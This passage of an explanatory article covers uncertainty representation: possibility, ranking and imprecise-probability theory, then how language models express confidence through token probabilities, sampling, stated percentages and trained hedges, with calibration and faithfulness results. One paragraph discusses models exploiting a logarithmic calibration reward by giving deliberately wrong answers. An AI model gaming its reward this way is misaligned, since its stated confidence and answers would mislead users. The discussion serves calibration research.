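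A system could also return to exact numbers only where it needs them. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) describes an algorithm that finds where in the network the conflict lies and what information would resolve it. That seems more useful for an assistant, which could then ask the doctor one specific question. However, *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) shows that in the worst case resolving a conflict is no easier than the full numerical calculation.

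Signs can handle one kind of inference that MYCIN could not. If a patient has diarrhoea, learning that the patient has typhoid makes a change in bacterial flora less likely, because typhoid already explains the symptom. The network represents this with a negative sign between the two causes. But a sign gives only the direction of a change in probability. An assistant can't determine from the sign alone whether a high heart rate raises the risk of sepsis from 1% to 2% or from 9% to 40%.

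### Possibility theory and ranking theory

Some systems grade belief but don't add the grades up. In possibility theory, which the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed in the 1980s, each event has a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the event would be no surprise at all, and 0 means that it is ruled out. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two values, not their sum. An event is certain to the extent that its opposite is impossible:

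$$\text{certainty of } A = 1 - \text{possibility of not-}A$$

Suppose the clinician gives "no sepsis" a possibility of 1 and "sepsis" a possibility of 0.4. Then "no sepsis" is certain to degree 0.6, and "sepsis" is certain to degree 0. A clinician who knew nothing would give both a possibility of 1, and both would be certain to degree 0. A single probability can't distinguish this ignorance from good evidence that the two are equally likely. Because the possibility of "A or B" is just the larger of their two possibilities, the grades could also be words, such as "barely possible" and "fully possible", as long as they have a fixed order.

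The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, published in 1988, measures disbelief in whole numbers. Rank 0 means that a person doesn't disbelieve a statement, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. A person believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0. Ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude, so updating beliefs means adding and subtracting ranks.

Suppose the clinician mildly disbelieves that the patient has sepsis, at rank 1. A positive blood test would be unsurprising if the patient had sepsis (rank 0) and mildly surprising otherwise (rank 1). To update on a positive result, the clinician adds these ranks to the old ones, then subtracts the same number from both totals so that the lowest is 0.

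| | Rank of sepsis | Rank of no sepsis | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1 | 0 | No sepsis |
| After one positive result | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| After two independent positive results | 0 | 1 | Sepsis |

The exact calculation in the previous section went from 12% to 52% to 90%, so here three levels are enough to follow it.

Ranking theory also defines plain belief so that a person who believes two statements believes that both are true. This fails if belief means a probability above some cut-off, the definition van Eijck and Renne study. For example, with a cut-off of 50%, a person would believe each of two independent statements that are 70% likely, but not that both are true, because the probability of that is 49%.

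Small risks do not add up in ranking theory. Suppose a ward has ten patients, and for each one the clinician disbelieves at rank 1 that the patient has sepsis. The rank of "at least one patient has sepsis" is the lowest of the ten ranks, which is still 1, so the clinician believes that the ward is free of sepsis. If each patient had an independent 12% chance of sepsis, the probability of at least one case would be 72%. Possibility theory has the same problem, because it takes the largest of the ten values, which is still small. Neither system provides a way to calculate an expected loss, so a clinician needs another rule to weigh a severe but surprising harm against a mild and unsurprising one.

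### Imprecise probability and its decision rules

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with numbers but does not require a single exact probability for each claim. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed versions that represent a person's uncertainty with a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences. The person is committed only to what all the members agree on.

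Suppose the committee's credences that the patient has sepsis range from 5% to 20%. Each member updates separately using Bayes' theorem. A positive result on the blood test moves the range to 30–67%, and a negative result moves it to 1–5%.

Before the test, the range straddles the 10% threshold. With the costs used earlier (9 units for a missed case and 1 for needless treatment), the members disagree about what to do:

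| Credence in sepsis | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 |

Theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines five of them, which give these results when applied to the sepsis costs:

| Rule | An option is permissible if... | Result |
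|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | its worst expected result is at least as good as any other option's worst | Treat (0.95 against 1.80) |
| Γ-maximax | its best expected result is at least as good as any other option's best | Don't treat (0.45 against 0.80) |
| E-admissibility | at least one member ranks it best or joint best | Either |
| Maximality | no single alternative is better according to every member | Either |
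| Interval dominance | its best expected result is at least as good as every alternative's worst | Either |

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows treatment because treating is better at 20%, and allows waiting because waiting is better at 5%. A clinician can then decide on other grounds, such as the patient's wishes. An automated alarm has to select one option, so its designers need a further rule for choosing between them.

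A third option shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose hourly monitoring has a loss of 0.92 whether or not the patient has sepsis. No member of the committee would choose it, because at every credence either treating or not treating has an expected loss of 0.90 or less. But Γ-maximin selects it, since 0.92 is lower than treatment's worst-case expected loss of 0.95. Maximality also permits it, because monitoring is better than treating at 5% and better than not treating at 20%. Only E-admissibility and Γ-maximax exclude it. Someone who thinks of monitoring as insurance against a bad estimate may accept choosing it, but the choice is harder to defend if one of the credences in the range is supposed to be right.

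The blood test moves the whole range above 10% if it is positive and below 10% if it is negative, so all five rules then agree. The indecision is useful here because it shows the clinician that the current evidence doesn't settle the matter and that a cheap test would.

### Ellsberg's problem

People often treat known odds differently from unknown odds, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an example in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player makes two choices between bets on a single draw, and each winning bet pays the same prize.

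| Choice | Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | I | Red | 1/3 |
| First | II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Second | III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Second | IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III because they know the odds of I and IV. No exact credences can justify both choices for someone who maximizes expected winnings. Such a person would prefer I to II only if they considered red more likely than blue. They would prefer IV to III only if they considered "blue or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore blue more likely than red. A set of credences avoids this contradiction. Someone who follows Γ-maximin chooses I and IV because their lowest expected winnings across the set are higher than those of II and III.

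It is less clear what the choices prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pattern robust among many experimental subjects, but it also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people suspect a trick. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet on an urn may well know what is in it, so a person with exact credences could reasonably avoid bets II and III.

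A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both get a 50% credence in heads, even though the evidence for the first is much better. An imprecise credence can represent this difference, with exactly 50% for the tested coin and perhaps a range of 0% to 100% for the other. Defenders of exact credences reply that the two credences still respond differently to new evidence, since one more toss barely moves the first but can move the second a lot. This reply works well for belief, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the tested coin.

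They also reply that 50% is already the neutral credence for someone who knows nothing. But the neutral answer can depend on how a question is worded. Suppose a doctor knows only that some bacteria take between one and two hours to double. Spreading credence evenly over the time gives a 50% chance that they take less than an hour and a half. Equivalently, the bacteria double between 0.5 and 1 times an hour, and spreading credence evenly over that rate gives a 67% chance instead. Chandler considers this kind of conflict probably the hardest problem for exact credences. A suitable set of credences avoids it.

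Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% can never learn anything from a fallible test. After any number of positive blood tests, the range is still 0% to 100%, because the ends never move and the credences between them still fill the whole range. Walley's solution is to start with a slightly narrower range. If it runs from 1% to 99%, for example, three independent positive tests would raise the lower end to 84%.

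New evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, which theorists call dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example in which you know nothing about a claim, but someone else knows whether it is true. That person writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and then paints over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads. You see the coin land with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%. The same happens if the negation faces up. White takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong, since you seem to have learned nothing about whether the coin landed heads. Defenders, who treat the range as a committee whose members each hold an exact probability, answer that each member has updated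 correctly and that the members differ about heads only because they disagree about the claim.

The width of a probability range does not reliably measure the quality of the evidence. The range for a coin toss can be narrow because the coin is symmetrical, even if nobody has collected much data. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range despite plenty of evidence.

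### Elga, Joyce and the two bets

James Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for coherent credences, also thinks that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives an example that seems to support this view. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to have a credence of exactly 54% that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more natural.

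Elga argues that the range is still irrational. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. You know in advance that both are coming, you learn nothing in between, and you care only about money.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

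Accepting both bets guarantees you $5, while refusing both leaves you with nothing. If you have an exact credence in rain, you will never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking when that credence is below 60% and bet B is worth taking when it is above 40%. But if your credence ranges from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility lets you refuse bet A because rain might be 80% likely, and then refuse bet B because rain might be only 10% likely.

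The same thing could happen in the hospital. Software that follows E-admissibility could start antibiotics at noon, as if the risk of sepsis were 20%, and stop them at one o'clock, as if it were 5%, with no new evidence in between. If an hour of treatment doesn't help, the patient gets only the side effects.

Elga rejects several ways to avoid this result. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you, and a person who finds an exact credence absurd should find an exact price just as absurd. You could narrow your range after each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to accept bet B whenever you have refused bet A. Elga objects that bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered you bet A, so if you care only about money, your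 earlier choice shouldn't matter.

The argument turned out not to work against Γ-maximin. Someone who follows this rule, and expects to keep following it, can predict how they will respond to bet B before deciding on bet A. If they accept A, they will then accept B, because a sure $5 is better than risking a loss. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and get nothing. So they accept both. Chandler proves that this works for any range, given some assumptions about the person's memory and self-knowledge, and that E-admissibility can still permit refusing both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the argument fails against Γ-maximin, but notes a different drawback, which is that people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

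Other critics deny that refusing both bets must be irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Sarah Moss compares the case to an ordinary change of mind. In Moss's example, you can't tell whether your elderly mother would be happier living with you or with your sister in another city. One day you lean towards your own home and refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next day you lean the other way and refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have left you one ticket better off, but you don't seem irrational. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, develops this idea, proposing that a person with an imprecise credence acts by accepting an exact probability for the purpose at hand, much as a lawyer can accept a client's innocence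 without believing it.

Moss's example is persuasive for a person who agonizes overnight, but less so for software that reverses its decision within the hour. Software does have an advantage over the person in Elga's example, because its designers can compare whole policies before it makes any choices. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, whatever the weather, so nearly all the proposed rules, including E-admissibility, would exclude a policy of refusing both at that stage. Elga's argument is therefore a good reason to make a system's choices fit together, but not to think that the evidence about the bag supports an exact number.

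The difficulty of scoring imprecise probabilities may matter more for AI. A developer can use the Brier score to reward an assistant for stating its actual credence, because the score is strictly proper. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) draw on a proof that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities, and argue that Joyce therefore can't hold both that accuracy makes credences rational and that credences should be imprecise. Without such a score, it is harder to train an assistant to state honest ranges than honest probabilities.

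## How language models produce confidence figures and hedges

A language model doesn't store a single credence that can be looked up, so developers usually get a confidence figure in one of three ways. They read the probabilities the model assigned to the text of its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to write a percentage.

### Token probabilities

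A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it calculates a raw score for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the sepsis assistant has to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, a developer can apply softmax to the scores of the listed options alone:

$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

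Here $s_i$ is the score of option $i$. If sepsis scores 1, a virus 2 and a drug reaction 3, their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%.

Free text has no list of options. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers get tiny values whatever their content. The usual remedy is to normalise for length, as Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*:

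$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is 0.27 and the length-normalised figure is 0.65. The length-normalised figure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and, unlike the product, is not the probability of any event.

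The probability a model gives a sentence applies to that wording, not to the claim it expresses, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of writing "The patient has sepsis", a 25% chance of writing "This looks like sepsis" and a 20% chance of writing "Sepsis is the cause". No wording gets more than 30%, but the assistant would give this diagnosis 75% of the time. A developer can sometimes add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but a complex claim has too many to list. Even the full total would measure only how likely the model is to make the claim, which can be high for a false claim, such as a medical myth that often appears in the training text.

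To try to get around the paraphrase problem, Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to label its own answers true or false, and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence figure. Paraphrases don't split this probability, because it is about whether the answer is right.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has usually committed to an answer by the time it writes the final one, so that answer's tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was shaky. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) blame this for the poor calibration of token probabilities in their experiments.

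### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A developer can ask the question ten times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence figure. If seven answers give a drug reaction as the cause and three give sepsis, the confidence in a drug reaction is 70%. A second model usually groups the answers by checking whether they imply or contradict each other.

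Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use a version that starts from one answer, $A$, and compares it with $k = 20$ more:

$$\text{confidence}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples that contradict } A}{k}$$

"August 1961" and "4 August 1961" don't contradict each other, so differences in wording don't lower the figure.

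A measure called semantic entropy also accounts for how the remaining answers are spread. It is $-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, and a higher value means more uncertainty. Ten answers split seven to three give 0.61. If the other three answers each named a different diagnosis, the largest group would still have 70% of the answers, but the entropy would be 0.94.

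Repeated sampling works with any model whose answers a developer can read, but it needs many answers to every question and another model to compare them. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, so an assistant that wrongly rules out sepsis in all twenty samples gets a confidence of 100%.

### Stated percentages

Asking for a percentage also works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the answer or one further request. Users can ask the model to reason before giving its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) introduced prompts for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which can reduce overconfidence in the first answer. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, a later variant adds "None of the above" and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

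The model can also choose a phrase that the developer has tied to a numeric range. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten such phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). On this scale, a 12% risk is "Really unlikely", and "Unlikely" means 30% to 40%.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the source of a model's statements of confidence by altering its internal activity at various points and blocking the flow of information between parts of the text. They found that the model forms an assessment while writing its answer, stores it at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when writing the confidence statement. The stored assessment also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This is evidence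 against the view of Vandeventer and colleagues that a model has learned only how people talk about confidence.

However, a model's stated confidence may not reflect useful information it has internally. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters), when simply asked for a percentage, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It cites Miao and Ungar, who found separate internal signals for how likely an answer is to be right and how confident the model will sound. The two signals were geometrically unrelated, so one can change without the other.

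| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal | Almost none | How likely the model was to write these words |
| Repeated answers | Text only | Often 5 to 20 more answers, plus a model to compare them | How consistently the model gives this answer |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens or one more request | The model's own written estimate that it is right |

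### Where hedges come from

Models first learn to hedge by imitating human text. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges in such text and found that their use varies by subject. An assistant may therefore hedge more about one disease than another because human writers do, not because its answers are less reliable.

Next, developers usually train the model on example conversations, a stage called instruction tuning. Examples can teach the model phrases that express doubt, but teaching it when to use them is harder. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain that the examples are fixed, while the right amount of doubt depends on what the model has learned so far. If the answer in an example is "I don't know" but the model would get the question right, the model learns to express unwarranted doubt.

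Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident phrases 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. The human raters didn't favour confident phrases either, but they marked hedges down. Models used more hedges than confident phrases before RLHF, but the reverse afterwards. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias with numbers, since every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence.

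Users can also ask for hedges. In the 2024 experiments by Yona and colleagues, models told only to answer the question wrote no hedges, even when their answers varied across repeated samples. When also told to convey uncertainty, the models hedged some answers, but often ones that didn't warrant it.

### How researchers score hedges

Researchers have to turn a hedge into a number before they can compare it with accuracy or with another confidence figure. Many use a second model as a judge, which estimates from the answer's wording alone how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true. This estimate is called decisiveness. "It is sepsis" should score about 1, and "It might be sepsis" much lower.

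The result depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, inserted hedges with known human ratings into 300 answers and compared the judges' scores with those ratings. Scores from the 2024 study's method correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, while scores from their own method correlated at 0.67. Yona and colleagues had found general agreement when they checked their judge on 100 answers, but the later test suggests that some early results came from a noisy measure. One judge prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives a score of 1, the most decisive possible, to a response that avoids the question, so a researcher who forgot to remove such responses would count refusals as complete confidence.

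Another method is to look up each hedge in a table of human ratings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. In the table, "impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. Looking up a phrase takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but the method assumes that the model uses the phrases as the raters did.

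### VOCAL: fitting hedges to accuracy

Duan and colleagues also developed VOCAL, a method that drops that assumption and learns a score for each hedge from how often the model is right when it uses that hedge.

The researchers first collected hedged answers. They gave seven models worked examples, a list of hedges, and 300 questions from each of six question sets on subjects such as mathematics, science and medicine. They then extracted the hedges from each answer and recorded whether the answer was right.

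If an answer contains several hedges, VOCAL averages their scores. For example, if "I think" scores 0.7 and "possibly" scores 0.5, an answer with both scores 0.6. The researchers chose averaging because psychologists have found that listeners tend to combine several probability phrases this way.

An optimiser then adjusts all the scores together to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the answers:

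$$-\bigl[z \log c_y + (1 - z)\log(1 - c_y)\bigr]$$

Here $c_y$ is the average score of the hedges in answer $y$, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If "probably" appeared alone in ten answers and seven were right, its best score would be 0.7. When hedges appear together, the optimiser estimates how much each contributes. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

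Some hedges are too rare for a reliable score. "Faint chance" might appear twice, both times in wrong answers, and get a score of 0. To prevent this, VOCAL adds a penalty when similar phrases have different scores:

$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i - c_j)^2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the similarity of phrases $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$, which the researchers set to 0.005, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty moves a rare phrase towards its neighbours, while a common phrase moves less because it has more data.

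VOCAL's weak point is its similarity measure. By default it counts shared runs of three characters, at least for single words, and spelling is a poor guide to meaning. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct runs, a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "very likely" share four of nine, or 0.44. The penalty therefore pulls "likely" harder towards its opposite than towards its stronger form. With such a small $\gamma$ this may do little harm to common phrases, but it could distort rare ones, so a measure based on meaning would be safer.

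The fitted scores separated right from wrong answers better than the human table did. On a set of school mathematics problems, scoring GPT-4o's hedges with the human table gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, and VOCAL raised it to about 0.6. Once fitted, VOCAL needs only one answer per question, but fitting it requires a few hundred questions with known answers. Increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 500 raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60.

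VOCAL's score for a phrase may depend on the questions the model was asked, so it doesn't establish what the phrase means in general for that model. On science questions, GPT-4o's fitted score for "very likely" was 0.355, while people rate the phrase 0.853. The gap may exist only because GPT-4o used the phrase on harder questions. The fitted score for "likely" was 0.000, which is hard to believe as a general fact about GPT-4o and may well come from very few examples.

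### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to express its confidence more accurately instead of reinterpreting its words afterwards. In 2022, Lin and colleagues sorted addition and subtraction problems into types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. This method can mislabel individual questions. For example, if GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong, the correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" still gets a low confidence label.

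The trained model stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of problems, such as naming any prime number below 208. It was too cautious on these problems because GPT-3 usually got them right, but had usually got the training problems wrong. The trained model also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training data. Five confidence words worked about as well as numbers, and meaningless labels worked slightly better than words like "lowest".

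Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be a more principled method, and researchers have since tried it. Most reasoning models learn from a simpler reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$\text{reward} = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose the assistant's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right:

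| Stated confidence | Expected right-or-wrong reward | Expected reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.21 |

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is the same whatever confidence the assistant states, so it gives the assistant no incentive to state its confidence honestly. Subtracting a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0 creates this incentive. An assistant with a 60% chance of being right then gets the highest expected reward by stating 60%. In general, if the true chance of being right is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q - p)^2$, which is highest when $q = p$.

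Even with a penalty for misjudged confidence, the assistant does best by choosing the diagnosis most likely to be right, because an answer given with an honest confidence of $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. An honest 60% earns 0.36, whereas an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0 despite being perfectly calibrated.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the reward used the logarithmic score, an honest 60% would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted rule avoids the problem if its penalties are bounded, but the logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded. It is less clear how often models exploit this in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues tried some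 rewards that allowed models to do so and found no concrete evidence that they did.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from decision thresholds. It defines a reward for each level of error risk that a user might accept, then averages the rewards over all levels from 0 to 1, which gives $z - (q - z)^2$. A model trained this way should be useful to people with many different thresholds, and to a hospital that hasn't yet chosen one.

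Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. The model had an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 under the right-or-wrong reward. On six kinds of questions that were not in the training, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.40. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised it to 0.46, and training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21. The improvement is large, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for a decision with a threshold of 10%.

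Even with such a reward, models tend to use only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues found that this pattern continues throughout reinforcement learning, because a model that almost never writes "40%" gets few chances to learn when 40% is right. Adding a round of supervised training beforehand improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

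*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that the problem comes from having the model write its confidence figure as text. The model samples one figure and gets one reward for it, so training can't directly calculate how a slightly higher or lower figure would have scored. The paper's method instead reads the confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust smoothly, and the paper reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration. If the approach holds up, the best figure to show a clinician may be one that the software displays beside the answer, rather than one the model writes.

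### Rewriting answers with calibrated hedges

A developer can also correct an answer's hedges after the model has written it. Yeh and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Several models read the answer and estimate how confident it sounds. The system fits a distribution to their estimates, with a mean and a measure of how closely they agree.
2. It corrects the mean using past answers that were known to be right or wrong. If answers that sounded 90% certain were right only 65% of the time, the correction lowers 90% to about 65%.
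3. It searches a list of hedges for those whose own distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. An editing model rewrites the answer with these hedges.

"The patient certainly has a drug reaction" might become "The patient probably has a drug reaction". The correction in the second step is called Platt scaling:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the original mean, $\mu'$ is the corrected one, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\sigma$ converts the result back into a probability. The system learns $w$ and $b$ from the past answers. In tests on five models and three question sets, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of questions it was fitted to.

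Models also wrote and rated the list of hedges, so the results show how other models would read the new wording, and people might read it differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses human ratings instead. It sorts hedges into confidence ranges 0.05 wide, then gives the rewriting model 20 random hedges from the range that matches each answer's target confidence.

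### Faithfulness

An answer is faithful if it sounds as confident as the model's internal signals indicate. Researchers usually estimate those signals from agreement among repeated answers, and compare them with decisiveness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{internal confidence}|$$

If the assistant flatly states a diagnosis that it gives in only 60% of samples, the faithfulness of that answer is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. For an answer with several claims, researchers average the gaps. (Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, for how little the truth would surprise a reader of the answer.)

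Faithfulness differs from calibration. Suppose the assistant gives the same diagnosis in 90% of samples, but such diagnoses are right only 60% of the time. A faithful answer would sound 90% certain and a calibrated one 60%. Liu and colleagues found that methods designed to improve calibration can make models less faithful.

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models in 2024. They averaged faithfulness over ten bands of internal confidence, so that a model couldn't score well just by being confident most of the time. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 on this measure. With ordinary prompts, all the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, but decisiveness was still only weakly correlated with internal confidence.

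That weak correlation is better evidence than the scores. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but some uninformative models would score higher. A model that hedged every answer to sound exactly 50% certain would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, above every model in the 2024 study. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges a lot.

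Later studies still find poor faithfulness, although better prompts help. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 question sets and found that simple requests to express uncertainty helped little. They then wrote "metacognitive" prompts, which tell the model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over those produced by a simple request for hedges.

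A model could also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings, for example by always using "perhaps" when its internal confidence is high. A reader who learned these meanings could then interpret its hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when it used the phrase on one set of questions, then checked how well this average predicted its confidence on another set. The average error for GPT-5 was 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different kind of task.

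Most models appeared to rank phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences without a hedge. A hedge from this model therefore indicates that it is less sure than usual, but the choice of hedge adds little information that carries over to other tasks.

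Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared two models with versions trained to reason and found no general improvement in faithfulness. The prompts that had helped ordinary models largely failed on reasoning models. Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper, by contrast, cites two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. These findings may not conflict, since Gani and colleagues scored the wording of each reasoning step and not just the confidence in the final answer.

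Gani and colleagues also found that the result depends on how researchers measure internal confidence. On very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average internal confidence was 0.82 with a method that uses the model's internal activity, 0.70 with repeated sampling and 0.61 with token probabilities. Scaling may explain part of this gap. The raw token measure has no upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8 and capped it at 1, and a different divisor would have given a different average. But if a model's internal confidence is this hard to measure, small differences in faithfulness between models mean little.

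The model got only 11% of those expert questions right, far below all three confidence figures. Yona and colleagues (2026) accept that faithful models will still make "honest mistakes", where a model is consistently wrong and sounds sure. They argue that faithfulness is still more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model needs only information about itself to express its own uncertainty. This is a good reason to train for faithfulness, but even a perfectly faithful assistant could be wrong in most of the cases where it writes "certainly not sepsis".

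## Whether a model's figures or its words track its accuracy better

Researchers have compared hedges, stated percentages and token-probability confidence on the same models, and their results conflict. Hedges track accuracy better than percentages in the two studies that tested the most models, but much of that lead comes from small, weak models. Among stronger models, percentages do about as well or slightly better. Token probabilities work best when the whole answer is a single letter, but often lose that advantage in longer text.

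### Multiple-choice tests

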